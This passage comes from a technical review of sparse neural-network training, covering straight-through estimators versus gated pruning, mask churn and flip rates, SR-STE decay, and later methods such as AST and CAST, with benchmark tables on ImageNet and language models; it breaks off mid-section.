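The experiments include a gated method, a gradual-pruning baseline in which sparsity rises along the same kind of schedule but removed weights don't return. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for three image classifiers of increasing depth. The last two columns show results after another 60 epochs of fine-tuning, during which DPF keeps its mask fixed.

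| Network | Sparsity | Gradual pruning | DPF | Gradual pruning, fine-tuned | DPF, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 90.55 | 90.88 | 90.54 | 91.76 |
| ResNet-20 | 95% | 89.21 | 88.01 | 89.24 | 90.34 |
| ResNet-32 | 90% | 91.69 | 92.42 | 91.76 | 92.61 |
| ResNet-32 | 95% | 90.86 | 90.94 | 90.93 | 92.18 |
| ResNet-56 | 90% | 93.14 | 93.95 | 93.09 | 93.95 |
| ResNet-56 | 95% | 92.14 | 92.74 | 92.50 | 93.25 |

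DPF performs better in every case except the smallest network at 95% sparsity, where it trails by 1.2 points. After extra epochs of training with the mask fixed, it leads there too, by 1.1 points. So DPF had apparently found a good set of connections, but their weights had not settled. Gradual pruning gained almost nothing from the extra epochs, probably because its mask had already been fixed for the last part of normal training.

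Measurements of the mask support this explanation. In another classifier at 95% sparsity, about 5% of the mask entries were still changing after epoch 157 of 200. Only 5% of the weights are active at this sparsity, so about as many entries were changing as there were active weights.

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained with DPF reached 75.48% accuracy at about 73.5% sparsity, compared with 74.25% for gradual pruning from the same dense baseline. At 82.6% sparsity, DPF reached 74.55% and gradual pruning 73.36%. At about 80% sparsity, DPF was less accurate than a better-tuned version of gradual pruning (75.13% compared with 75.58%), although it lost less accuracy relative to its own dense baseline. These comparisons isolate the effect of gradients to masked weights less well than the one in *Sparse-BitNet*, because DPF also recomputed its mask far more often than the gradual-pruning baseline, which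 did so once per epoch.

### The order reverses at 95% sparsity

The strongest evidence that dense gradients are not always better comes from ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where Zhou and colleagues compare the plain straight-through estimator with gradual pruning. The straight-through estimator is more accurate at 80% sparsity (76.2% against 75.6%) but less accurate at 95% (68.4% against 70.6%).

A second straight-through method, DNW (Wortsman and colleagues), shows the same reversal. *Soft Threshold Weight Reparameterization for Learnable Sparsity* (Kusupati, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) collects results for DNW and for STR, the method it introduces. STR learns a threshold for each layer, masks weights whose size is below the threshold, and subtracts the threshold from the size of the rest. Masked weights get no gradient from the loss, so STR is also a gated method. Its sparsity levels differ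 slightly from the round numbers in the table.

| Sparsity | Gradual pruning (gated) | STR (gated) | DNW (straight-through) | Plain STE (straight-through) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75.6 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| 90% | 73.9 | 74.3 | 74.0 | not given |
| 95% | 70.6 | 70.4 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
| 98% | 57.9 | 61.5 | 58.2 | not given |

The two straight-through methods agree closely at 95%, so a flaw in one implementation is unlikely to be the explanation. However, both papers report the same published gradual-pruning numbers, so the table contains only one set of gradual-pruning runs. At 98%, DNW is slightly ahead again. Both DNW and gradual pruning apply the same sparsity to every layer, which leaves ResNet-50's first layer with only 188 weights, so the 98% results may reflect that bottleneck more than the gradient rule.

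### Why the order might reverse

Differences in training explain the straight-through estimator's advantage at 80% sparsity better than its deficit at 95%. The gradual-pruning numbers come from *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, where training lasted about 102 epochs (128,000 steps of 1,024 images) and the dense network reached 76.69% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained for 120 epochs with a different learning-rate schedule, and their dense network reached 77.3%. Relative to these baselines, both methods lose about 1.1 points at 80% sparsity, so the straight-through estimator's advantage disappears. At 95%, the straight-through estimator loses 8.9 points and gradual pruning loses 6.1, a wider gap than in raw accuracy.

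Longer training can also change the results as much as the gradient rule does. When gradual pruning got 1.5 times as many steps and denser first and last layers, it reached 76.52% at 80% sparsity, higher than either straight-through method in the table.

The distribution of weights across layers does not explain the reversal. Kusupati and colleagues reran DNW with the layer-by-layer sparsities that STR had learned. At 94.8% overall sparsity, DNW reached 69.72% accuracy and STR reached 70.97%. At 95.15% sparsity, DNW reached 68.01% and STR 70.23%, but at 90.23% sparsity they were only 0.3 points apart. This comparison is more closely matched than the one with gradual pruning, because STR also takes its training settings from Wortsman and colleagues.

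A more likely cause is that both gated methods start dense or nearly dense and become sparse gradually, while DNW is sparse from the start of training. In the best gradual pruning runs, pruning began only in the third phase of the learning-rate schedule. By then, the weights have had so much training that the first step of the argument for dense gradients no longer holds.

Increasing sparsity gradually may also help by itself. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) tests this on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, by pruning it in either one step or several, with a trained correction of fixed size to repair the damage. At 50% sparsity, perplexity on WikiText-2, a standard test text, was nearly the same: 6.54 with one step and 6.66 with gradual pruning. At 90%, it was 34.17 with one step and 20.98 with gradual pruning, and four steps were enough to reach 22.04. The schedule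 alone can therefore make a large difference at high sparsity and almost none at moderate sparsity, which resembles the pattern on ResNet-50.

The schedule can't be the whole explanation. DPF and its gradual-pruning baseline both started dense and increased sparsity in the same way, yet DPF still did worse on ResNet-20 at 95% sparsity. Holding the mask fixed reversed that result, which suggests that dense gradients hurt late in training if they keep changing which weights are active. At 95% sparsity there are 19 masked weights for every active one, all still changing and able to replace it. Jayakumar and colleagues suspected a similar problem at high sparsity, a "teetering effect" between active and masked weights of nearly equal size. They penalized the masked weights more heavily to stabilize the mask.

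### When removed weights never return

The clearest case of good results without masked weights re-entering comes from pretrained language models. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pretrained model and gradually raises its sparsity while continuing to train the remaining weights, and it never restores a weight it has removed.

Their method, called BEST, chooses weights by more than magnitude. It scores each one by

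$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat v_i\, w_i^2$$

where $\hat v_i$ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. This approximates how much the loss would rise if the weight became zero. The optimizer already stores $\hat v_i$, so the score needs no additional gradient computation.

The comparison methods prune the model in one step and then retrain it with a fixed mask for the same training budget. The strongest of them overall is SparseGPT, which chooses its mask by how much each layer's output would change. On LLaMA-2-7B, whose perplexity on WikiText-2 is 5.47 without pruning, the results were:

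| Sparsity | SparseGPT, then retraining | BEST |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | 35.53 | 19.67 |

Neither method can restore a weight it removed by mistake. BEST may do better because it makes fewer mistakes, since it removes weights in small portions and rescores the remaining ones after they have adapted, but it also uses a different scoring rule. Jang and colleagues report no matching version with dense gradients and re-entry, so dense gradients might still improve on these results. But a language model can clearly work at 95% sparsity with blocked gradients, provided it learned its weights before pruning began.

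## Inaccurate gradients and mask churn

Sending dense gradients to masked weights also has drawbacks, which appear well below 95% sparsity. Hu and colleagues trained a translation model with the straight-through rule and 2:4 masks. It scored 24.98 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better), while the same model without masks scored 26.15. Adding a small decay to the masked weights raised the sparse model's score to 25.94, so the missing weights account for only a small part of the gap.

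Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the gradients for masked weights are inaccurate, that the resulting bad updates make the mask unstable, and that the unstable mask lowers accuracy. The inaccuracy follows from a short calculation, and several experiments show the instability. It is much harder to establish whether the instability lowers accuracy.

### A gradient computed at zero

The straight-through rule computes a masked weight's gradient with the weight at zero, then applies it to a stored value that usually isn't zero. Let $g(x)$ be the dense gradient at effective weights $x$. The rule updates $w$ with $g(m \odot w)$, whereas a network that computed with all its stored values would use $g(w)$. A first-order expansion gives the difference:

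$$g(w) - g(m \odot w) \approx H\,(w - m \odot w)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient of weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. The vector in brackets holds the stored values of the masked weights and is zero elsewhere, so the error for weight $i$ is the sum of $H_{ij} w_j$ over the masked weights $j$. In *CAST*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep only the weight's own term, $H_{ii} w_i$, and conclude that the error is proportional to the size of the stored value.

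In the neuron with stored values (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7) and input (1, 2, −1, 0.5), the curvature for the second weight is its input squared, or 4. The dense gradient for that weight is −1 with the weight at zero, but would be −1.4 if the weight were active at its stored value of −0.1. The formula gives exactly this difference, 4 × −0.1 = −0.4. The error is harmless here because both gradients have the same sign.

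The error becomes harmful as the stored value grows. While the second weight stays masked, its own growth doesn't affect its gradient, so the rule keeps increasing it past 0.25, the value that would bring the neuron exactly to its target. At 0.69, with the active weights unchanged, its gradient would be −1 + 4 × 0.69 = +1.76 if it were active, but the rule would still use −1 and increase the weight further. This is why the same neuron's loss jumped to 0.84 when the mask activated the weight.

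The error is small when the masked values are small or when the loss curves little in their direction. Magnitude pruning helps because it masks the smallest weights, but it helps less as sparsity rises. If the stored weights follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the smallest 50% of them account for about 7% of the sum of squared weights, the smallest 90% for about 56%, and the smallest 95% for about 72%. The mismatch may therefore have contributed to the straight-through rule's poor results at 95% sparsity, although no experiment in that comparison measured it.

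The same mismatch adds a term that may not vanish to the convergence result in *Dynamic Model Pruning with Feedback*. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move, its squared error is at most $L^2$ times the squared length of the masked values. Even for a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum and no other flat points, the paper proves convergence only to a neighborhood of that minimum. According to the paper, this is expected because the best dense model may have no good sparse approximation.

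But it is debatable whether $g(w)$ is the right standard. The finished network will not use the masked weights, so a gradient computed at the pruned network is the one that suits the model people will actually deploy. For the active weights, it is exact. The stored value of a masked weight matters only when the mask brings the weight back, and then it matters all at once. If nothing else changes, switching weight $i$ on changes the loss by about

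$$g_i w_i + \tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} w_i^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at zero. That gradient predicts only the first term. For the neuron's second weight at 0.69, the first term is −0.69 and the second is +0.95, so the loss rises by 0.26 although the gradient predicts a fall.

### Measuring mask churn

Zhou and colleagues introduced Sparse Architecture Divergence (SAD), the number of mask entries that differ between two iterations $i$ and $j$:

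$$\mathrm{SAD}_{i:j} = \lVert m_j - m_i \rVert_1$$

Hu and colleagues divide the change over one optimizer step by the number of weights $D$, which gives the flip rate:

$$r_t = \frac{\lVert m_t - m_{t-1} \rVert_1}{D}$$

Huang and colleagues also track the initial flip rate, the fraction of entries that differ from the initial mask $m_0$. Liu and colleagues (2021) measure exploration with the ITOP rate, the fraction of weights that have been active in at least one mask so far. *SparseOpt* (2026) uses this rate to study RigL.

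The table applies all four to two groups of four weights under a 2:4 mask.

| Step | Mask | Flip rate | SAD from step 0 | Initial flip rate | ITOP rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1100 1010 | – | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 1010 1010 | 25% | 2 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1100 1010 | 25% | 0 | 0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 1100 0110 | 25% | 2 | 25% | 75% |

The flip rate is 25% at every step, even though step 1 activates a new connection, step 2 reverses that change, and step 3 activates another new one. Exploration and back-and-forth changes can therefore have the same flip rate, but they differ in initial flip rate and ITOP rate.

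Flip rates at different sparsities are also hard to compare. With a fixed number of active weights, each swap changes two mask entries, so the flip rate can't exceed twice the smaller of the density and the sparsity. This limit is 100% at 2:4 sparsity but only 10% at 95% sparsity. A 5% flip rate would mean replacing a twentieth of the active weights at 2:4 and half of them at 95% sparsity.

### A mask that never settles

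Hu, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *S-STE*, show how the straight-through rule can oscillate with a loss that has two weights, only one of which the mask keeps:

$$L = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

The stored values start at (0.2, 0.1) and the learning rate is 0.25. The dense gradient is $2(p_1 - p_2)$ for the first weight and the negative of that for the second. Without a mask, one step moves both weights to 0.15 and reduces the loss to zero.

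With the mask, the effective weights start at (0.2, 0), so the loss is 0.04 and the gradient is (0.4, −0.4). The straight-through rule moves the stored values to (0.1, 0.2), and the mask switches to the second weight. The effective weights are now (0, 0.2), so the gradient changes sign and the next step returns the stored values to (0.2, 0.1). The table lists the stored values and the loss for this rule, for gating with storage, and for a mask that stays on the first weight. In a tie, the mask keeps the first weight.

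| Step | Straight-through | Gating with storage | Fixed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.2): 0.04 | (0.1, 0.1): 0.01 | (0.1, 0.1): 0.01 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.05, 0.1): 0.01 | (0.05, 0.1): 0.0025 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.2): 0.04 | (0.05, 0.05): 0.0025 | (0.025, 0.1): 0.0006 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.025, 0.05): 0.0025 | (0.0125, 0.1): 0.0002 |

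The straight-through rule swaps the two weights forever, with a flip rate of 100% and a loss of 0.04. The fixed mask halves the active weight at every step, and its loss approaches zero.

A smaller learning rate would not fix the straight-through rule. The two gradient entries always sum to zero, so the stored values always sum to 0.3. The mask keeps the larger value, which must be at least 0.15, so the loss can never fall below 0.0225. Correcting the gradient mismatch by using the dense network's gradient would not help either. The first step would move both stored values to 0.15, where that gradient is zero, and the sparse network would stay at a loss of 0.0225.

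The mask also keeps switching under gating with storage, but the loss falls to zero because only the active weight moves, and it always shrinks. The obstacle in this example is therefore the growth of the masked weight rather than the switching.

The example favors freezing by design. Training can reach zero loss under either mask by shrinking the active weight to zero, so exploring the other mask has no benefit. The earlier two-weight example favors the straight-through rule because its mask started on a weight that could not bring the loss to zero. A real network probably has some groups of weights like each example, and neither example shows which kind is more common.

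### Jumps in the loss

As in the neuron example, the loss changes smoothly while the mask stays the same but can jump when the mask swaps one connection for another. Hu, Zhu and Chen identify three problems these jumps cause: updates can go in a direction that raises the loss, the gradient cannot be used to predict how much an update will help, and the mask can oscillate. They demonstrate the first two on GPT-2, a family of language models OpenAI released in 2019.

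They ran plain gradient descent on a small fixed dataset to rule out noise from random batches. In a dense network, a small enough step always lowers the loss. With the straight-through rule and 2:4 masks, the loss of a 774-million-weight model often failed to fall.

They located the cause in a model with 124 million weights. For each of the first 6,000 steps, they compared how the loss changed when they updated only the weights and when they updated both the weights and the mask. Updating only the weights mostly lowered the loss, but updating both frequently raised it, and the new mask very often gave a higher loss than the old one. Since both measurements use the same updated weights, the mask accounts for the entire difference.

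The gradient also predicts that a step should reduce the loss by roughly the learning rate times the gradient's squared length. The actual decrease closely matched this prediction in the dense 774-million-weight model but was often smaller than predicted in the sparse one, especially when the prediction was large. A longer step is more likely to change the mask, and the gradient does not account for the jump this causes.

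These measurements cover only the immediate effect of a mask change. A newly activated weight can raise the loss at first but still help once the other weights have adjusted to it. Hu, Zhu and Chen don't report whether the loss recovered after each change, so the experiment shows that swaps raise the loss when they happen, but not that they make the finished network worse.

### More churn than in dense training

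Zhou et al. and Hu et al. use dense training as a baseline for how much churn is normal. They apply the magnitude rule to a dense network's weights during training and record which weights the rule would mask. The network never uses this mask, so the measurement does not affect training.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far each layer's mask had diverged from its initial state after 1 and after 10 iterations. The divergence was larger under the straight-through rule than under dense training in every layer, and the gap grew between the two measurements. The mask therefore becomes less stable almost immediately, but these measurements cover only a tiny part of training.

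Hu and colleagues followed the translation model for much longer. In dense training, the flip rate rose and then fell. It was consistently higher under the straight-through rule, a pattern they call a "flip rate explosion". According to Hu, Zhu and Chen, the flip rate in transformers can stay at 6% throughout training. At that rate, the average mask entry changes about once every 17 steps, so many connections have little time to learn before the mask removes them.

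The flips are concentrated in certain blocks of weights. Hu and colleagues choose masks for 4 × 4 blocks, and each mask must satisfy the 2:4 pattern along both rows and columns so that the backward pass can also run faster. Of the 90 such masks, the procedure picks the one that keeps the largest sum of absolute weights. After 20 epochs, they counted how often each block had flipped and measured the gap between the sums for its best and second-best masks. The straight-through run had more blocks with both many flips and a very small gap than the dense run did. Hu and colleagues describe these blocks as stuck at "dilemma points", switching back and forth between two nearly equal masks as in the two-weight example.

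These swaps may do harm, because two masks that keep almost the same total weight can still give very different outputs, as they did in the neuron example.

### Does churn cause the loss of accuracy?

Zhou and colleagues report that high divergence correlates with poor performance, but their first evidence compares a dense network with a sparse one. The dense network would probably be more accurate no matter how stable the sparse network's mask was, because it can use all its weights.

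Experiments that vary the decay on masked weights are more informative. Zhou and colleagues tested several decay settings on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. A negative setting, which makes masked weights grow, produced the most divergence and the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 68.5%. Moderate positive decay lowered divergence and raised accuracy. In the translation model, stronger decay kept lowering the flip rate, but BLEU rose from 24.98 without decay to 25.94 and then fell to 25.62 at the strongest setting. Validation loss fell from 4.164 to 4.033 and then rose to 4.060. So more stability helped only up to a point, although the decline at the strongest setting is small and could partly be noise.

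Besides changing churn, decay shrinks the stored values of masked weights, which makes their gradients more accurate and makes the jump smaller if they return. The improvement could come from any of these effects. Hu, Zhu and Chen provide some evidence that mismatch itself increases churn. Their method uses a continuous pruning function and multiplies the effective weights by a constant. Larger constants usually gave higher flip rates, which they attribute to the wider gap between stored and effective weights. But less churn was not always better here either. Without this scaling, the flip rate should be lowest, yet BLEU was 25.28, compared with 26.3 for their preferred constant.

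A cleaner test would change how often the procedure recomputes the mask and leave the updates alone. The available results of this kind don't agree:

- *Bi-directional Masks for Efficient N:M Sparse Training* (2023) reports that short intervals make training unstable because the connections change too often. But its intervals control how often the method reorders the weights to build a separate mask for the backward pass, so they affect the gradients too.
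- *Dynamic Model Pruning with Feedback* reports the best performance with an interval of 16 steps.
- Huang and colleagues found no accuracy benefit from updating the mask more often than every 10 batches, and they report no harm. Their network computes with all its weights until training ends and uses the mask only to decide which weights to shrink, so a flip causes no sudden change in the output.

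The result from Huang and colleagues fits the idea that the damage comes from the jump in the effective weights rather than from the mask change itself. A drawback of longer intervals under the straight-through rule is that masked weights can drift further before the next mask update.

The best evidence that churn does harm is that ResNet-20 gained accuracy at 95% sparsity once *Dynamic Model Pruning with Feedback* held its mask fixed after normal training. But the paper suggests that churn helps, because its method tends to oscillate among several local minima and this wider exploration leads it to a better one. Both can be true if changing the mask is useful early in training and harmful late.

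Too little churn also tends to accompany worse results. Zhou and colleagues point out that a mask fixed at initialization has zero divergence throughout training and performs badly. In *Sparse-BitNet*, the run with blocked gradients also had a low flip rate and worse perplexity. *SparseOpt* attributes the advantage of changing masks over fixed ones to exploration, following Liu and colleagues' proposal that a network must try a diverse enough set of connections.

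Only a modest amount of mask change may be useful if the weights start out well trained. Huang and colleagues began with pretrained language models, and the total share of mask entries that flipped ranged from 3.4% in a model with 13 billion weights to 16.1% in one with 125 million. For LLaMA-2-7B, it was 4.7%, less than the straight-through rule can change in a single step when training a transformer from scratch.

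### The proposed healthy profile

Hu and colleagues hypothesize that in healthy training the flip rate rises at first and then gradually falls to zero. The early peak should be high enough for the network to try different connections while the mask is still based on poor evidence. The rate should then fall low enough for the weights to settle, because a late swap discards training and leaves little time to recover.

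Dense training has this profile, so they use it as the baseline. Early in training, they divide the sparse network's flip rate by a dense network's at the same step. They recommend a ratio between 0.60 and 0.95 and warn that accuracy may drop at 1 or above. The comparison takes only a few training steps, which helps when a full run needs a lot of compute.

Still, there is no strong theoretical basis for using the dense run's flip rate as the benchmark. The dense network never uses the mask, so mask changes don't affect its training, and its flip rate may not be the best one for a network that does use the mask. The recommended range is a rule of thumb drawn from experiments.

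The learning rate also causes part of the profile. Zhou and colleagues saw divergence grow rapidly during the first five epochs, while the learning rate rose from 0 to 0.1. If the learning rate falls almost to zero, the weights barely move and the mask stops changing, whether or not it is good. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem when comparing decay settings by using the same learning-rate schedule for every run.

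A falling flip rate is weak evidence of a good mask unless the runs share a schedule. Even then, it helps to plot the initial flip rate alongside it, as Huang and colleagues do. Early in training on GPT-2, their method moved further from its initial mask than SR-STE did, and then it stabilized. In the two-weight oscillation, the flip rate stays at 100% while the initial flip rate alternates between 100% and 0%, because the mask keeps returning to its initial state.

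## Sparse-refined straight-through estimation and later fixes

The sparse-refined straight-through estimator (SR-STE) of Zhou and colleagues pulls masked weights towards zero to stop them from growing unchecked under the straight-through rule. Later methods change the strength or form of this pull, or change the pruning function so that its output does not jump when a masked weight returns.

### The SR-STE update

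SR-STE adds one term to the straight-through rule:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\big(g + \lambda\,(1-m)\odot w\big)$$

As before, $g$ is the dense gradient at the effective weights $m \odot w$. The factor $1-m$ is 1 for masked weights and 0 for active ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. An active weight therefore takes an ordinary gradient step. A masked weight takes the same step but also loses a small fraction of its stored value:

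$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,w_i - \alpha g_i$$

This decay gradually reduces the influence of old gradients. If a masked weight's gradient stays constant, its stored value settles at $-g_i/\lambda$ instead of growing forever, so the weight can return only if $|g_i|/\lambda$ exceeds the size of an active weight it competes with. The decay is slow in practice. With the $\lambda = 0.0002$ and peak learning rate of 0.1 that Zhou and colleagues use, a masked weight without a gradient would take about ten epochs on ImageNet to shrink to 37% of its value.

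Zhou and colleagues considered stabilizing the mask by either restraining the masked weights or strengthening the active ones. They chose the first because the gradients of masked weights are less accurate. Decaying every weight at the same rate would not help, since it would leave their order, and therefore the mask, unchanged.

The decay also roughly corrects the gradient mismatch, which is about the weight's curvature times its stored value. SR-STE adds $\lambda$ times the stored value, as if every masked weight had curvature $\lambda$. In the neuron with input (1, 2, −1, 0.5), the second weight has a curvature of 4 and a gradient of −1. With $\lambda = 4$ and the active weights held fixed, its stored value would settle at 0.25, which would bring the neuron to its target if the weight were unmasked. But a single $\lambda$ can't match the curvature of every weight.

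### The objective and what the penalty competes with

Hu and colleagues write the problem that SR-STE tries to solve as

$$\min_w \; L(m \odot w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert (1-m)\odot w \rVert^2$$

While the mask stays the same, the gradient of the second term is the SR-STE decay. Ordinary gradient descent on this objective would only shrink masked weights, because the exact gradient of the first term is zero for them. SR-STE instead replaces that zero with the dense gradient, which allows them to grow.

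The loss $(p_1 - p_2)^2$, on which the straight-through rule oscillated forever, shows what the decay changes. Let $a$ be the active weight and $b$ the masked one, with a learning rate of 0.25. One step gives

$$a \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad b \leftarrow \left(1 - \tfrac{\lambda}{4}\right)b + \tfrac{1}{2}a$$

For positive weights and $\lambda$ between 0 and 4, the new $b$ is larger than the new $a$, so the mask still flips at every step. But both weights now shrink towards zero, which is the best solution. The table gives the stored values and the loss for a run starting from (0.2, 0.1).

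| Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.2): 0.04 | (0.1, 0.175): 0.031 | (0.1, 0.15): 0.023 | (0.1, 0.1): 0.01 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.163, 0.088): 0.026 | (0.125, 0.075): 0.016 | (0.05, 0.05): 0.0025 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.2): 0.04 | (0.081, 0.147): 0.022 | (0.063, 0.1): 0.01 | (0.025, 0.025): 0.0006 |
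| 4 | (0.2, 0.1): 0.04 | (0.134, 0.073): 0.018 | (0.081, 0.05): 0.007 | (0.013, 0.013): 0.0002 |

In the long run, the weights shrink by about 9% per step at $\lambda = 1$ and 19% at $\lambda = 2$. The flip rate is still 100% in both cases, so the decay here shrinks the stored values without stabilizing the mask.

This example is easy on SR-STE because the loss and the penalty both favor zero. Hu, Zhu and Chen object that in general the penalty competes with the loss. It can't compete over the current output, which doesn't depend on masked weights, but it does affect which weights return. Consider a network that may keep only one of two weights, with the loss

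$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - 0.45)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_2 - 1)^2$$

Keeping the second weight is better because the loss can then fall as low as 0.101, compared with 0.5 when keeping the first. Training starts at (0.5, 0.4) with the first weight active and a learning rate of 0.1.

| $\lambda$ | Stored values in the long run | Mask | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both near 1.45 | Keeps switching | Between about 0.2 and 1 |
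| 1 | (0.45, 1) | Keeps the second weight | 0.101 |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.33) | Keeps the first weight | 0.5 |

Without decay, whichever weight is masked keeps growing until it displaces the other. With too much decay, the better weight can never return once masked, because its stored value settles at $1/\lambda$, which is below 0.45. The mask stably keeps the better weight only when $\lambda$ is between about 0.45 and 2.2. The penalty does compete with the loss, and some of that competition is needed to stop the switching.

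Hu, Zhu and Chen also object that results depend heavily on $\lambda$ and that the loss still jumps when the mask changes. It jumps because a masked weight returns at its full stored value, although the decay usually makes that value smaller.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues tested SR-STE on image classifiers with 2:4 masks. They also compared it with Nvidia's standard recipe, which trains a dense network, prunes it once and then retrains it.

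| Network | Straight-through, 120 epochs | SR-STE, 120 epochs | Nvidia's recipe, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 76.8 |

The dense ResNet-50 reached 77.3%, so SR-STE recovered two thirds of the accuracy that the straight-through rule had lost. The negative decay ($\lambda = -0.00002$) that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 68.5% was only a tenth as strong as the usual decay. It would have enlarged a masked weight that received no gradient by about 80% over the run.

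They tried two other corrections on ResNet-18. A constant pull towards zero, independent of the weight's size, raised accuracy by about 0.9 points over the straight-through rule, compared with 1.3 for SR-STE. A correction proportional to the masked weights' gradients instead of their values gave 69.4%, slightly worse than no correction.

At higher sparsity, SR-STE reached 71.5% accuracy on ResNet-50 with a 1:16 pattern. Gradual pruning reached 70.6% at 95% sparsity, but its network had only 1.28 million parameters, compared with 3.52 million for SR-STE. The result therefore doesn't show that SR-STE solves the straight-through rule's problem at 95% sparsity.

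### Why transformers needed a different decay

As with ordinary weight decay, Adam rescales the SR-STE decay if it is part of the gradient but not if it is a separate change to the weight. Leaving out momentum, the decay moves masked weight $i$ by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\lambda w_i}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}+\epsilon} \quad\text{(in the gradient)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha\lambda w_i \quad\text{(on the weight)}$$

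Suppose two masked weights each have a stored value of 0.05, with $\lambda = 0.000006$. The first has gradients of typical size 0.00001, and the second 0.000001. If the decay is added to the gradient, the weights shrink per step by about 0.03 and 0.3 times the learning rate, respectively. If the decay is applied directly to the weights, both shrink by 0.0000003 times the learning rate, which is negligible next to an Adam step of up to about one learning rate.

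Hu and colleagues therefore add the decay to the gradient, which they call masked decay. Masked weights still receive the dense gradient and keep their stored values, but those with weak gradients now shrink faster. They argue that this breaks near-ties between masks, whereas decaying the weights evenly leaves competing weights close together. In the language model BERT-base, applying the decay to the gradients reduced the flip rate, but applying it to the weights did not. Loshchilov and Hutter had designed AdamW to stop Adam from rescaling ordinary weight decay in this way, but here the rescaling is useful.

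The original SR-STE may have suited Adam better than this comparison suggests. Zhou and colleagues trained a 2:4 translation model with Adam, and it scored 27.23 BLEU, compared with 27.31 for the dense model. Their formula puts the decay next to the gradient, so it fits either version.

On Hu and colleagues' translation model, the best decay, with $\lambda$ at a few millionths, raised BLEU to about 25.9, close to the dense model's 26.15. In a separate comparison, their full method, which also includes a final phase of dense training, scored 26.48. A dense model with feed-forward layers half as wide, which needs about the same computation, scored 26.12. So 2:4 sparse training did better than a smaller dense network on this task, although the dense phase may account for part of the lead.

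The best $\lambda$ varied widely between models:

| Model | Best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (from Zhou and colleagues) | 0.0002 |
| Transformer-base (translation) | 0.000001 |
| BERT-base | 0.000006 |
| DeiT-tiny (image classification) | 0.002 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.00006 |
| GPT-2, 350 million | 0.0002 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.0002 |
| GPT-2, 1,558 million | 0.00006 |

The best $\lambda$ for DeiT-tiny is 2,000 times the best for the translation model, and the GPT-2 models show no clear trend with size. Differences in gradient scale may explain part of the spread. Multiplying the loss by ten would barely change ordinary training with Adam, but it would make the same $\lambda$ about ten times weaker.

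Within a single model, the choice of $\lambda$ can matter much less. On the translation model, the largest of the five positive settings was more than 300 times the smallest, yet all five scored between 25.62 and 25.94. The objection about sensitivity is therefore strongest when a designer copies $\lambda$ from another model instead of checking early flip rates against a dense run.

### Decay that grows during training

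A constant $\lambda$ has to suit both the start of training, when the mask should change freely, and the end, when it should settle. *Pruning Large Language Models with Semi-Structural Adaptive Sparse Training* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) instead introduces AST, a method that increases $\lambda$ linearly from zero during the first quarter of training and then holds it constant. Masked weights get the dense gradient throughout, and the decay shrinks their stored values only slowly at first.

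AST also leaves the decay out of Adam's running average of the gradient and adds it just before Adam rescales the step. The decay therefore depends only on the weight's current value, while under masked decay the average still includes decay from earlier steps.

AST starts from pretrained language models and uses distillation, which trains the sparse model to match the dense model's output probabilities. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity for 2:4 models. All the sparse versions use distillation.

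| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 350M | GPT-2 774M | OPT-125M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 29.95 | 21.72 | 19.43 | 27.76 |
| Fixed mask | 32.93 | 24.18 | 21.95 | 31.06 |
| Constant decay | 32.84 | 24.04 | 21.73 | 31.08 |
| Growing decay (AST) | 32.23 | 23.65 | 21.29 | 30.22 |

With a constant decay, letting masked weights learn and return was barely better than keeping the mask fixed, and on OPT-125M it was slightly worse. A growing decay lowered perplexity by 0.4 to 0.9 compared with a constant one. Distillation had a much larger effect, and without it, perplexity on the smallest GPT-2 was 39.29. These models start from well-trained weights, so their first masks are probably already good, leaving less to gain from changing them.

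### CAST: compute with every weight until the end

*CAST* (Huang and colleagues) avoids the gradient mismatch by computing with all the network's weights throughout training and using the mask only to select which ones to decay. The "masked" weights therefore get exact gradients at their stored values, but the network isn't sparse until the final pruning.

The method replaces Adam's running average of the gradient, here called $\mu$, with a mixture for the selected weights:

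$$\tilde\mu = \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\mu + \frac{t}{T}\,\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$$

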